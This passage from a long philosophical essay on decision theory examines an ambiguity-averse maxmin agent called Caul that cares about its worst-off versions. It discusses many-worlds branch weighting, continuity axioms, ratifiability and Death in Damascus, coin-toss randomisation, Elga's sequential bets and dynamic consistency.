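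An offer to trade places distinguishes the two Cauls even more directly. Suppose both versions have had to take bet 1, and someone offers to let the one at 40% swap with the one at 60%. A self-locating Caul that expected to survive the move would pay up to 22¢, the difference between −6¢ and +16¢. The whole-collection Caul would pay nothing, because after the trade one version would still expect −6¢ and the other 16¢.

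A preference can favor one particular version without being self-locating. If every version wanted the one in the 47% world-part to prosper, they would all want the same thing, and an outsider could state it without the word "me". Caul's concern for the worst-off version is also impersonal, but it picks out that version by how badly off it is, not by its world-part, and different actions can make different versions the worst off.

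### What are the versions?

So far we have treated all the versions as real, because Caul believes they are. Suppose instead that only one exists, and the others are just ways the agent might be, for all it knows. A self-locating preference still makes sense, since the agent can worry about which possible self it is. A whole-collection preference is much odder, because an agent that gave up 16¢ in the 60% world would be making a real sacrifice for somebody who doesn't exist.

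Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as concrete as ours and have their own inhabitants. This doesn't help Caul much, because if every possible world exists, then whatever Caul decides, some world contains somebody just like Caul who takes bet 1 and faces bad odds. Caul needs a collection whose fortunes depend on what Caul does.

Lewis also discussed the idea that a person is an aggregate with parts in many worlds. He didn't object to calling such an aggregate "Adam", but he denied that it could be a single subject of beliefs and desires, because its parts are causally isolated and each has its own attitudes. Likewise, talk of what "Caul as a whole" wants is shorthand for a preference that every version of Caul happens to have. Self-locating versions have no common preference once they know where they are, so there is nothing that the whole collection wants.

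The versions might also be copies. In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) describes a machine with a red button and a tape of numbers. Whenever somebody presses the button, their universe disappears and N successor universes replace it, identical except that each has a different number added to its tape. The inhabitants know this and like to bet on the next number. Since each of a bettor's successors will see a different number, a bet divides goods among them.

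Before anyone presses the button, there is one person with several successors, and it is unclear what it would mean for her to wonder which of them she is. Kent makes this point about quantum measurements, where he finds nothing in the mathematics that corresponds, before the measurement, to "Alice, who will see spin up". The philosopher Simon Saunders disagrees, and holds that even before the measurement Alice does not know where she is located in the whole. Caul's case avoids this dispute because the coin has already landed in every world-part and every version already exists, so each can sensibly wonder which one it is.

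### Caring about branches in many-worlds physics

The many-worlds, or Everett, interpretation of quantum mechanics is the main setting in which philosophers have taken real versions of oneself seriously. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability that the Born rule gives its result in standard quantum mechanics. But if results with weights 0.9 and 0.1 are both certain to happen, it isn't obvious what the 0.9 is a probability of.

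In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed to answer this with decision theory. He and the philosopher David Wallace argued that a rational person who believes in branches must bet as if the weights were probabilities. According to Hilary Greaves (2004), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, the weight measures how much it is rational to *care* about each successor, and a person facing a measurement needn't be uncertain about anything. She has more reason to want the chocolate to go to a successor in a heavier branch, because more of her future lies there.

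Suppose a bet gains 10¢ in a branch with weight 0.9 and loses 20¢ in a branch with weight 0.1. Someone who cares about each successor in proportion to its branch's weight values the bet at 0.9 × 10¢ − 0.1 × 20¢ = 7¢ and accepts. Someone who cares only about the worst-off successor values it at −20¢ and refuses. This second person differs slightly from Caul because each of her branches contains a settled result, whereas Caul's world-parts contain odds. She resembles the version of Caul for which all uncertainty is ambiguity. But she and Caul both have whole-collection preferences and ignore the weight of the worst part.

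Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, raised the most direct objection to Greaves's proposal. Decision theory takes what people care about as given and prescribes how to pursue it. If all the branches are real, people can have preferences about the whole arrangement of branches. Maximising the weighted sum is one way of ranking such arrangements, and someone who ranks them differently would be irrational to follow that rule. The objection doesn't apply to an ordinary one-world gamble, because only one of the possible results ever exists.

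Price also thinks it doesn't matter whether any of the successors is "me". He imagines making a choice that affects a group of children, and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. The news changes nothing if his reborn self still cares about the whole group, or even if his reborn self cares only about that one child, because he knew all along that there would be a child with those concerns. He could start choosing based on his chances of being each child, but rationality doesn't require it. In this report's terms, someone with a whole-collection preference can rationally keep it after learning that he is a member of the collection.

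Greaves replied, in a panel discussion that Price reports, that branching differs from dividing goods among other people. With branches, as with an ordinary gamble, everyone who receives something is me, so it makes sense to add up the results. Price answered that the only self relevant to decision theory is the one making the choice. His answer seems right as far as the theory goes, but it shows only that feeling as Greaves does is one permissible attitude among several.

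#### Spread, weight and particular successors

Price offered two reasons why a sensible person might not want to maximise the weighted sum. One is that the sum does not reflect how fortunes are spread among his successors, and he might care about that. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of his seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many parents would choose the equal division, although nobody gains by it.

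Caul, however, would be indifferent between the two wills, because the worst-off child gets $1,000 under both. Price also thinks we might refuse to let any successor fall below some baseline, which is close to Caul's attitude. But he finds unequal good luck much less objectionable than unequal bad luck, so someone might buy a lottery ticket to make certain that one successor wins the jackpot, at a trivial cost to the rest. Caul would never buy that ticket, because its worst-off version would lose the price of the ticket.

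His other reason concerns the weights. Price imagines that a shark at Bondi Beach has bitten off his right leg. A clinic offers to grow a mirror image of his left leg and attach it, with a small risk that he will end up with no legs, and he consents. Then he learns that the clinic actually copies his whole body, takes the good leg from the copy and attaches it to him, leaving a legless twin in another ward. He is now far less happy with the plan. Being certain that he will be the one with two legs doesn't console him, and neither does hearing that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight.

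In the one-world version of the story, he could disregard the legless man because that man very probably wouldn't exist. Greaves can't use a low weight in the same way, because the person in the low-weight branch certainly exists and his pain is real. Greaves suggested we might say there is *less* of such a successor, although he is no less real. Price couldn't see why concern for someone's welfare should depend on how much of him there is.

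One technical reply is that people can't simply treat all branches equally, because physics doesn't settle how many branches there are. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give each of N branches a weight of 1/N, but not for an agent that cares about its worst-off successor, because that agent needs to know which results occur but not how many branches contain each.

Kent described several attitudes an agent might take to its successors. A "Price-Rawlsian", named partly after the political philosopher John Rawls, looks first at the least satisfied successor. This agent breaks ties by the total weight of the branches where someone is that badly off, and then by the next-worst fortune. A "future self elitist" wants the best possible self to exist somewhere and cares little about the others. A more extreme elitist also wants this best self to be better off than the others by as large a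 margin as possible. Other agents consider the median successor, or how their successors would vote.

To see how far these attitudes diverge, compare a safe option worth 10 units in every branch with a risky one worth 40 in branches of total weight 0.4, 5 in branches of weight 0.5, and −20 in branches of weight 0.1 (illustrative figures):

| What the agent looks at | Safe option | Risky option | Choice |
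|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 10 | 16.5 | risky |
| Worst-off successor | 10 | −20 | safe |
| Best-off successor | 10 | 40 | risky |
| Median successor | 10 | 5 | safe |
| Vote, by weight | 0.6 in favour | 0.4 in favour | safe |

Kent holds that each of these strategies is well defined and has a coherent motive, and that it would be dogmatic to call all but one irrational. Some look peculiar as ways to gamble in a single world. But an elitist who believes in branches knows that the best possible self will exist, whereas a gambler in a single world doesn't know this.

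He also shows that one person can hold both kinds of preference at different times. I might now want the world to contain a future copy of me who is a king and another who is a beggar, because I value variety. I might also know that if I find myself the beggar, I will do whatever I can to become a king. My wish for variety is about the whole collection of copies, while the beggar's wish is about himself, and he can have it without learning anything new about how many kings and beggars there are.

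#### Caring more about a version and being more likely to be it

Weights can measure how important an outcome is or how likely an agent is to find herself in it. These are easy to confuse, and Kent separates them with two simulated universes. In the first, a button press produces three identical simulations in which the tape shows 0 and one in which it shows 1. In the second, a press produces one simulation of each kind, but the inhabitants of the 0 simulation feel everything three times as intensely. In both universes, an inhabitant has some reason to give the 0 outcome three times the importance of the 1 outcome. But only the first universe, with its extra copies, gives her any reason to think that she is more *likely* to find herself looking at a 0.

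A bet gains 10 units on 0 and loses 20 on 1. If there are three successors on 0 and one on 1, their average gain is (3 × 10 − 20)/4 = 2.5. If there is one successor on each, but the one on 0 has feelings three times as strong, the average gain is (3 × 10 − 20)/2 = 5. Someone who cares about the welfare of all her successors takes the bet in both universes, so her choice doesn't show which one she believes in. Kent notes that anyone can restate "this branch is N times as important" as "utilities in this branch are N times as large". The insurance buyer's purchases likewise revealed only the product of probability and utility.

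The weight m(i) in Caul's utility function therefore needn't be the probability that Caul is version i. A whole-collection Caul can use the weights without any opinion about which version it is.

### The axiom that worst-branch caring breaks

Wallace's main reply to such alternatives is that they conflict with the axioms of rational choice. According to Kent, Wallace requires a rational agent to rank all its options, be consistent over time, ignore microscopic differences and mere branching, and have continuous preferences. Caring only about the worst branch violates continuity. Kent says this explicitly about the corresponding postulate in a related system by Greaves and Wayne Myrvold. He also says that Wallace's continuity axiom rules out strategies based on a fixed percentile of successors, and caring only about the lowest is the extreme case of such a strategy.

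Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough change can't overturn a definite preference. Suppose that option A gives 10¢ in every branch and option B gives 5¢ in every branch, so that everyone prefers A. Now change A so that it loses 20¢ in a branch of weight w. Someone who averages by weight values the changed option at

(1 − w) × 10¢ − w × 20¢ = 10¢ − 30¢ × w,

and still prefers it to B as long as w is below 1/6. Someone who cares about the worst branch values it at −20¢ for any w above zero, even a billionth, and switches to B. As w shrinks, the value stays at −20¢, and it jumps to 10¢ only when w reaches zero.

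Caul satisfies the continuity axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin agents satisfy. That axiom concerns mixtures with known odds inside each state, and a slight change in the odds within a world-part changes that part's expected payoff only slightly. Caul fails a different continuity test because of a jump that comes from changing how large a world-part is, a quantity that doesn't appear in the maxmin rule.

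Kent thinks that the axioms merely restate a preference for averaging in a more abstract form. Price similarly complains that they assume from the start that people don't care about the whole arrangement of branches. Someone with Caul's preferences, who cares only about the worst branch, would not accept the continuity axiom, so it can't be used to argue them out of their view. But the axiom does show that they must let a branch of almost no weight override all the others, even when that branch is only a cent worse.

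Tiny branches can matter to an agent that averages, too. Kent points out that a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ contributes −100,000 to the average, and that the axioms don't exclude such utilities. In practice both kinds of agent would have to search the lightest branches for disasters, but an averager has to worry only about enormous losses, while the worst-branch agent's whole decision depends on finding the very worst branch. If utilities have no lower limit, there may not be a worst branch. Caul avoids this problem as long as its set of priors gives it a manageable collection of world-parts.

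Deutsch and Wallace want to explain why the weights deserve to be treated as probabilities, so they have to show that rationality *requires* people to care about each version in proportion to its weight. To defend Caul, one only has to show that rationality permits caring in some other way. If Price and Kent are right, caring only about the worst-off version is permissible, but so are the elitist's preferences, and their arguments give no reason to prefer Caul's.

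### "Why ain't you rich?"

Soares describes a believer in many worlds who wants humanity to survive in at least one branch. This is a whole-collection preference, because a person can have it without knowing which branch they are in. Taken literally, it also violates continuity, because the value it assigns jumps as soon as the weight of the surviving branch rises above zero. Yet in *Knightian uncertainty* Soares allowed that this preference need not be crazy, and then said that Caul *is* crazy. Since he tolerated one preference that jumps at zero weight, he must have objected to Caul for some other reason, which the dialogue at the end of the post suggests.

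In the dialogue, Soares asks people who use the maxmin rule why they aren't rich. An agent like Perry answers that nature hates it. Soares can point to the money he has made by playing the same games, but Perry only envies his luck. An agent like Caul answers that it may be poor in this world-part, but it is richer than Soares in others. With Percy's coin, this is true on average. If Soares takes bet 1 and Caul declines, Soares is 16¢ ahead in the 60% world-part and 6¢ behind in the 40% one.

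Only a whole-collection Caul could say this sincerely. To a self-locating version that has discovered where it is, another version's 6¢ is no comfort.

Soares replies that he cares about his other selves too, and has already counted them. Caul says that Soares weights them by their measure, while Caul counts only the one in the least convenient world. Soares brings up the Game of Drawers, in which Caul's version at box 1 probably lost $1,000 and his own was certain to gain $2. Caul answers that its version still had the higher expected gain ($3 against $2). When Soares points out that he did better overall once box 2 is included, Caul repeats that these are its preferences.

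Caul then challenges Soares with a quantum version of his thousand-sided die, in which every roll happens in some branch. The risky package that Soares took pays 101 units of utility on every roll but the losing one, and the safe package always pays 100. (He put the risky package's advantage at 1, which is the total over all thousand branches. The average is only 0.001.) Compared with the safe package, the risky one gives 999 versions of Soares 1 unit more each and one version 998 units less. Caul asks how Soares could let that version of himself fail so badly.

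Soares answers that the unlucky version knew the risks and would make the same trade again. So his losing version doesn't have a self-locating preference either. It accepts its own loss for the sake of the collection, just as a version of Caul at 60% gives up its gain. Soares and Caul disagree about what is good for the collection, since Soares adds up the fortunes of its members and Caul looks only at the lowest. Caul asks whether the versions that profited will shed any tears for the one that lost. Soares, speaking from the many worlds in which he is richer, tells it not to worry.

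## Would the agent stand by its choice once it is made?

The version of Soares that lost on the thousand-sided die would make the same trade again. Caul may be unable to stand by a choice even before it knows the result, because choosing an action determines which version is worst off, and that version might have done better under a different action.

Philosophers call a choice ratifiable, or stable, if it is still the best one by the standard the agent has once it has made it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea for cases in which an act is evidence about the world but has no influence on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a ratifiable act informally as one that is optimal if chosen. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives a formal definition. Let U_A(B) be the expected utility of option B, calculated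 on the assumption that the agent chooses A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if

U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every available option B.

Assuming that the agent chooses A changes the agent's probabilities in Jeffrey's cases, but in Caul's case it changes which version of the agent counts. Caul's choice is therefore stable if no other option has a higher expected payoff in the world-part where the chosen option does worst.

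### Bet 1, bet 2 or neither

Suppose the bookmaker lets Caul take bet 1, bet 2 or neither, but not both.

| Caul chooses | World-part it then cares about | Bet 1 there | Bet 2 there | Neither | Best option there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 40% heads | −6¢ | +16¢ | 0¢ | bet 2 |
| Bet 2 | 60% heads | +16¢ | −6¢ | 0¢ | bet 1 |
| Neither | any (all tied at 0¢) | 110p − 50 | 60 − 110p | 0¢ | one of the bets |

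None of Caul's three options is stable, although the maxmin rule ranks refusing both bets first. If Caul chooses bet 1, it cares about the version that would gain most from bet 2, and if it chooses bet 2, it cares about the version that would gain most from bet 1. If it refuses both, every version gets 0¢, but one of the two bets is always worth at least 5¢, whatever the chance of heads p. Dividing its concern among several of the tied versions doesn't help, because averaging their chances of heads gives another chance between 40% and 60%.

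Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine theories on which what a person ought to do, given their beliefs, can depend on what they believe they will do, which they call Decision Dependence. Caul's choice of either bet is self-frustrating in a similar way, because making it gives Caul a reason to have chosen differently. An agent that cared only about its *best-off* version would have the opposite problem. If it took bet 1, it would care about the version at 60%, for which bet 1 is the best option. If it took bet 2, it would care about the version at 40% and be just as satisfied with its choice. Both choices would be self-reinforcing, so stability wouldn't help it decide between them.

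Caul's position is easier when the bookmaker offers only bet 1. Taking the bet is unstable, because the version at 40% would rather have nothing. Refusing again leaves all the versions tied, but it can now be stable, depending on how Caul breaks the tie. If Caul cares about the version at 40%, the bet is worth −6¢ and Caul is content to have refused. The same is true for any version whose chance of heads is at most 5/11. If Caul instead cares about the version at 60%, or equally about all of them, it will wish it had taken the bet.

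The maxmin rule doesn't settle how to break such a tie, since every tied version gives the action the same value. The tie-breaking convention in Caul's utility function can therefore determine whether Caul is content with its choice, even though the convention made no difference to what Caul chose.

### Letting a fair coin choose

Caul can do better in the three-option case if it may toss a fair coin and take whichever bet the coin picks. As before, the toss happens separately in every world-part. Let q be the probability of taking bet 1 and 1 − q the probability of taking bet 2. The expected gain in a world-part with chance of heads p is

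q(110p − 50) + (1 − q)(60 − 110p) = 5 + 220(q − ½)(p − ½) cents.

With a fair coin, q is ½, so the last term is zero and every version expects 5¢. The versions are tied, so Caul may direct its concern at the one with a 50% chance of heads. For that version, bet 1, bet 2 and the coin toss are each worth 5¢, and refusing is worth nothing. No option is worth more than the toss, so the choice is stable.

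No other mixture of the two bets is stable. If q is above ½, the version at 40% is the worst off and would gain most from bet 2. If q is below ½, the version at 60% is the worst off and would gain most from bet 1.

The pair q = ½, p = ½ is called a saddle point. Caul can't raise the expected gain by changing q while p stays at ½, and a hostile opponent couldn't lower it by changing p while q stays at ½. In general, if f(q, p) is the expected payoff, then at a saddle point (q*, p*)

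f(q, p*) ≤ f(q*, p*) ≤ f(q*, p) for every q and p.

The second inequality means that p* is among the worst odds for the choice q*, so Caul is entitled to care about the version facing them. The first means that no other choice is better at those odds, so q* is stable. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point when the agent has finitely many options, can mix them freely, and has a closed and convex set of priors. If only the 40% and 60% world-parts exist, no version faces p* = ½. Caul must then divide its concern equally between the versions in those two parts, which it can do because they are tied for worst off.

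The first inequality also holds for an ordinary Bayesian. Someone with a credence of exactly ½ in heads, and no interest in other versions of themselves, expects 5¢ from the coin toss and can't do better. This Bayesian could therefore also make Caul's cautious choice.

Abraham Wald, who brought the worst-case rule into statistics, had proved a much broader result of this kind. A statistical procedure's risk is its expected loss given a particular truth about the world. A Bayes procedure minimises the average risk under some prior. Wald's complete class theorem, in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), shows that under weak conditions, for any non-Bayes procedure there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher whatever the truth is. A statistician therefore gains nothing by using a non-Bayes procedure, even if the aim is to guard against the worst case.

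*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) applies the theorem to ambiguity. An agent that uses Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility theory, but it always chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, even if it follows the worst-case rule.

No single credence justifies both of Percy's separate refusals. Tossing a coin between the bets requires a credence of exactly ½, which justifies neither refusal. The Bayesian who matches Percy's choices can therefore differ from one decision problem to the next.

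### Sticking to the coin's answer

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) explicitly states two conditions for the result. The agent must be able to randomise, and it must be able to commit to whatever the randomisation picks. The second condition is harder for an agent like Caul to meet. Suppose the coin picks bet 1. On its own, bet 1 is still worth −6¢ at worst, while another toss is worth 5¢, so the agent wants to toss again. The same will happen after the next toss, and there is no obvious point at which the agent would stop.

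Bade attributes the difficulty to a conflict between two attractive principles. An agent should carry out a plan that was best when the plan was made, and the result of an independent coin toss shouldn't change the agent's ranking of the bets, because the toss is no evidence about them. A Bayesian can satisfy both principles. But Percy ranks refusing above bet 1 before the toss, so if the coin picks bet 1, he has to reverse that ranking or abandon the plan. Bade shows that agents who carry out all their best plans, including randomised ones, can't be told apart from Bayesians by their behaviour.

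Some markets let investors commit in advance by placing limit orders, which fix the terms of a trade. An investor who dislikes ambiguity and already knows an asset's price may refuse to trade over a wide range of prices. Percy, for example, would buy a ticket that pays $1.10 on heads only below 44¢ and would sell one only above 66¢. But Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) show in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* that if investors use limit orders, all their investment behaviour matches that of some expected utility maximiser.

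Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang tested how people respond to a coin flip whose result somebody else enforces. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Each subject made a single bet, on white, green or yellow. A bet on white wins 49% of the time, but using a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time however the second urn is filled. Howard Raiffa had proposed this hedge in 1961.

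Some subjects could choose to have a third party toss the coin after the draw, with the experimenter placing the bet for them. The rest would have had to imagine a toss and stick to it. Some in each group also watched two short videos before betting. The first considered the coin once the colour of the ball was settled, when the chance of winning is 50% either way. The second considered it once the coin had landed, when the subject holds a bet with no known chance of winning. These are the percentages who bet on white:

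| Coin toss | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Subject has to imagine it | 45% | 58% |
| Experimenter carries it out | 37% | 23% |

The changes within each row could be due to chance, but the difference between 58% and 23% is large and very unlikely to be. Kuzmics and colleagues say they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The difference suggests that many people would accept the hedge if somebody held them to it but won't rely on a toss they have to enforce themselves. The 23% who still bet on white are harder to explain. Caul would have taken the enforced coin, since it gives every version a better chance than white does.

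### Death in Damascus

The best-known unstable decision in philosophy comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, quoted at length in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019). Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there, because the appointment had always been in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death's appointment book is based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier.

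Gibbard and Harper were introducing causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, in this theory, the probabilities depend on an option causally and not merely as evidence. If the man decides on Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book says Aleppo. His choice can't change the book, so Damascus looks better. If he then decides on Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

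Harper treats the story as a zero-sum game in which meeting Death is worth −100 to the man and a reprieve is worth 0. Neither city is a ratifiable choice, but a fair coin toss between them is, and it guarantees him an expected utility of −50. This assumes Death can predict that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land.

Perry can be in the same position. If nature set the weighting earlier by predicting Perry's choice, then when it takes bet 1, Perry believes that the coin is weighted to 40% heads and that bet 2 would have gained 16¢. If nature can instead reset the odds whenever Perry changes its mind, switching gains nothing, and Perry can refuse both bets without regret.

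Caul differs from both because it learns nothing about any coin by making its choice. It knew from the start which world-parts exist and what the odds are in each. Armendt defends causal decision theory by arguing that a rational choice must rest on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when it chooses. As the man notices which way he is leaning, he learns something about where Death will be, and he should use that information. His later assessment is therefore better informed than his earlier one, which is a reason to defer to it. That reason doesn't apply to Caul, whose later concern differs from its earlier one but is no better informed.

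Philosophers also disagree about how much a lack of stability matters. Harper would choose the best ratifiable option. Where there is none, he regards the case as pathological and accepts that the theory makes no recommendation. Schwarz thinks a theory shouldn't leave cases without a recommendation so easily. He imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister immediately kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. Simply picking one of the cities then seems better than deliberating, although neither choice is ratifiable.

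A choice can also be stable and bad. In an example of Skyrms's that Harper discusses, a very good predictor has put money under three shells:

| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 10¢ | nothing | nothing |
| Shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only unmixed choice that is ratifiable. An agent who picks it believes the other shells are empty, so it does not regret taking the 10¢. If the agent can randomize and the predictor's guesses follow the same proportions, choosing shell 2 two-thirds of the time and shell 3 one-third of the time is also ratifiable. This mixture is worth about $73 on average.

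Mixtures may not be available or free. Armendt mentions a version in which Death tracks down anybody who randomises, and warns against solving a problem by adding options to it. *Dicing with death* discusses a case from Arif Ahmed in which the man can pay a small fee for a coin toss that Death can't predict. The toss cuts his chance of dying from nearly 1 to ½, yet under causal decision theory it seems he shouldn't pay for it. If he is completely undecided, he already gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, so paying doesn't appear to improve his chances.

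A fee has a similar effect on Caul. If a toss costs 1¢ and Caul has no free way to randomise, the toss leaves every version with 4¢. The toss is still Caul's best option by the maxmin rule. But one of the two bets is worth at least 5¢ in any world-part, so the toss is no longer stable, however Caul breaks the tie. A Bayesian wouldn't pay for the toss either, because naming the better bet would save the fee.

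### When the standard stays the same

All these calculations assume that once Caul has chosen, it applies its concern for one version to the options it turned down. If Caul instead has a whole-collection preference, it judges every option by how the worst-off version would fare if all the versions took it, so its ranking is the same before and after it chooses. If it refuses, it may notice that the version at 40% would have gained 16¢ from bet 2. But it doesn't regret refusing, because if all the versions had taken bet 2, the one at 60% would have expected to lose 6¢, which is worse than refusing by Caul's standard.

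Soares and Levinstein (2017) make a related move in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they propose functional decision theory. Their agent considers which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than evaluating one physical act while holding the other instances of the function fixed. Caul's versions all decide in the same way, so it is natural for Caul to compare the outcome if they all refuse with the outcome if they all accept.

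This reply is convincing, but it changes how we should understand Soares's description. He wrote that once Caul takes bet 1, it cares only about the version at 40%. If that were literally true, Caul would pay up to 22¢ to swap bet 1 for bet 2 as soon as it had bet 1, and up to 22¢ to swap back. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* holds that maximising expected utility is not enough to choose among options like these, which change an agent's beliefs and desires and so change their own expected utility. A Caul with a constant standard avoids the problem because its desires never change. It cares only about the lowest expected payoff in the collection, and the version at 40% is the one with that payoff when every version takes bet 1.

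The objection still shows that no fixed distribution of concern over the versions can justify refusing both bets. A stable option is the best one for some distribution that stays the same whatever Caul does. Refusing is never best in this sense, because at any fixed weights one of the bets is worth at least 5¢. Caul therefore can't defend its refusal by saying that it values some versions more than others, as a parent might defend a decision by pointing to a sick child. It has to defend ranking whole collections of versions by their minimum.

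Caul still prefers the free coin toss, with its minimum of 5¢, to refusing, so it needs to take whichever bet the coin picks. Suppose each version plans to take bet 2 if the coin picks it but to back out if the coin picks bet 1. The version at 60% then has an even chance of getting nothing or a bet worth −6¢, so it expects −3¢. Backing out therefore lowers the minimum across the whole collection from 5¢ to −3¢, which gives Caul a reason to follow the toss as long as it keeps judging the whole plan and not just the bet in front of it.

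## Does it stay consistent when it learns something or faces bets in sequence?

Caul could keep to the result of its own coin toss by continuing to judge its whole plan. A commenter on Soares's posts pointed out that an agent that judges only the bet in front of it has more trouble. Suppose the bookmaker tosses a fair coin and offers bet 1 if it lands heads and bet 2 if it lands tails. If Percy has to answer before the toss, he accepts, because the gamble is worth 5¢ under every prior. If he answers after seeing the coin, he knows which bet he faces. Either bet is worth −6¢ at worst, so he refuses.

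Percy can work this out in advance. He will end up with nothing if he looks at the coin, so he would rather not look, and he would pay up to 5¢ for the bookmaker to keep the coin covered until he has answered. These are his possible plans:

| Plan | Weighted coin at 40% heads | Weighted coin at 60% heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever bet comes up | +5¢ | +5¢ | +5¢ |
| Accept bet 1, refuse bet 2 | −3¢ | +8¢ | −3¢ |
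| Refuse bet 1, accept bet 2 | +8¢ | −3¢ | −3¢ |
| Refuse whichever bet comes up | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |

Before the toss he ranks the first plan highest, but if he sees the coin, he carries out the last plan. A fair coin picks the bet, so the bookmaker isn't responsible for this.

Percy has also learned nothing about the weighted coin. The usual way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes's rule to each one separately (prior-by-prior updating), and after the fair coin lands heads, his probabilities for the weighted coin still run from 0.4 to 0.6. In his original plan, if the weighted coin had a 40% chance of heads, a possible gain of 16¢ on bet 2 more than made up for a possible loss of 6¢ on bet 1. Once the fair coin has landed heads, he can't get bet 2, so he stops counting it. Another reader answered that this looked more like a problem with updating than with the maxmin rule.

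### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, raised a related objection that doesn't involve a coin toss. Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent hears about both bets in advance, decides whether to take bet A, and then immediately decides whether to take bet B. It cares only about money and learns nothing about H along the way.

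Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true. Someone confident of H might prefer to take only bet B, and someone who doubts H might prefer to take only bet A. But an agent that refuses both gives up a certain $5, so Elga holds that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one. An agent with a single probability for H always does, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

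Now suppose the agent's probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%. The lowest expected gain is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. A maxmin agent that considers each bet in isolation refuses both.

Elga discusses several ways for an agent with a range of probabilities to avoid this. It could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then it would pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, even though it has a range because the evidence doesn't support such an exact figure. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, which would make bet B acceptable. Elga objects that by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make a person confident that it will rain.

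The agent might instead refuse bet A while planning to accept bet B, and then stick to the plan. Elga objects to this using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has refused bet A or was never offered it, and the same is true of refusing bet B. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept bet B in the first case but let her refuse it in the second. He makes the same objection to the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational.

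Two years later, Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the maxmin rule escapes his criticism. A maxmin agent that knows it will keep following the rule can reason backwards from bet B. If it already holds bet A, adding bet B raises its worst case from −$5 to +$5, so it will accept. If it has refused bet A, it will also refuse bet B. Its first decision is therefore between $5 and nothing, so it takes bet A.

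This reply doesn't conflict with what Elga said about Sally. An agent that has refused bet A treats bet B as it would if it had never heard of bet A. If the agent has accepted bet A, it accepts bet B because bet A loses money when H is true and bet B covers that loss.

Other philosophers deny that refusing both bets is irrational. According to Elga, Isaac Levi embraced this consequence of his own theory because he thought that forbidding it would make people's probability judgements too rigid over time. Unlike the victim of a Dutch book, an agent that refuses both bets has lost nothing that it had. Elga admits that he has no further argument and can only invite readers to imagine the case vividly. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences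 of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks that Elga has not established his case.

The backward reasoning is a better defence, because we can accept it without approving of an agent that knowingly turns down $5. But it doesn't help Percy with the fair coin. He would pay not to look because he already foresees what he will do after looking. Elga notes that the maxmin rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

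### Why something has to give way

Two principles conflict in cases like Percy's. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. Consequentialism, as economists use the term, requires it to ignore what it would have received on branches that it now knows did not occur.

Ellsberg's urn shows that a person with the usual preferences can't both stick to the choices she planned earlier and ignore payoffs that are no longer possible. She prefers red (1a) to black (1b), but black or yellow (2b) to red or yellow (2a). Then somebody draws a ball and tells her that it isn't yellow. Bets 1a and 2a are now bets on red, and 1b and 2b are bets on black. If she ignores what yellow would have paid, she must rank red and black the same way in both cases, but her earlier preferences require her to choose red in the first case and black in the second.

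With prior-by-prior updating, she chooses red both times. Given that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. She therefore abandons 2b, which she preferred before she learned this.

An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because a prize on yellow doesn't affect how it ranks the two bets. For a maxmin agent, the prize affects which prior is the worst, so the agent can't just subtract the prize when yellow is ruled out. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, says that a theorist can have any two of the following: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and full generality in representing attitudes to ambiguity. A theorist can also have all three in part.

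### Paying not to look

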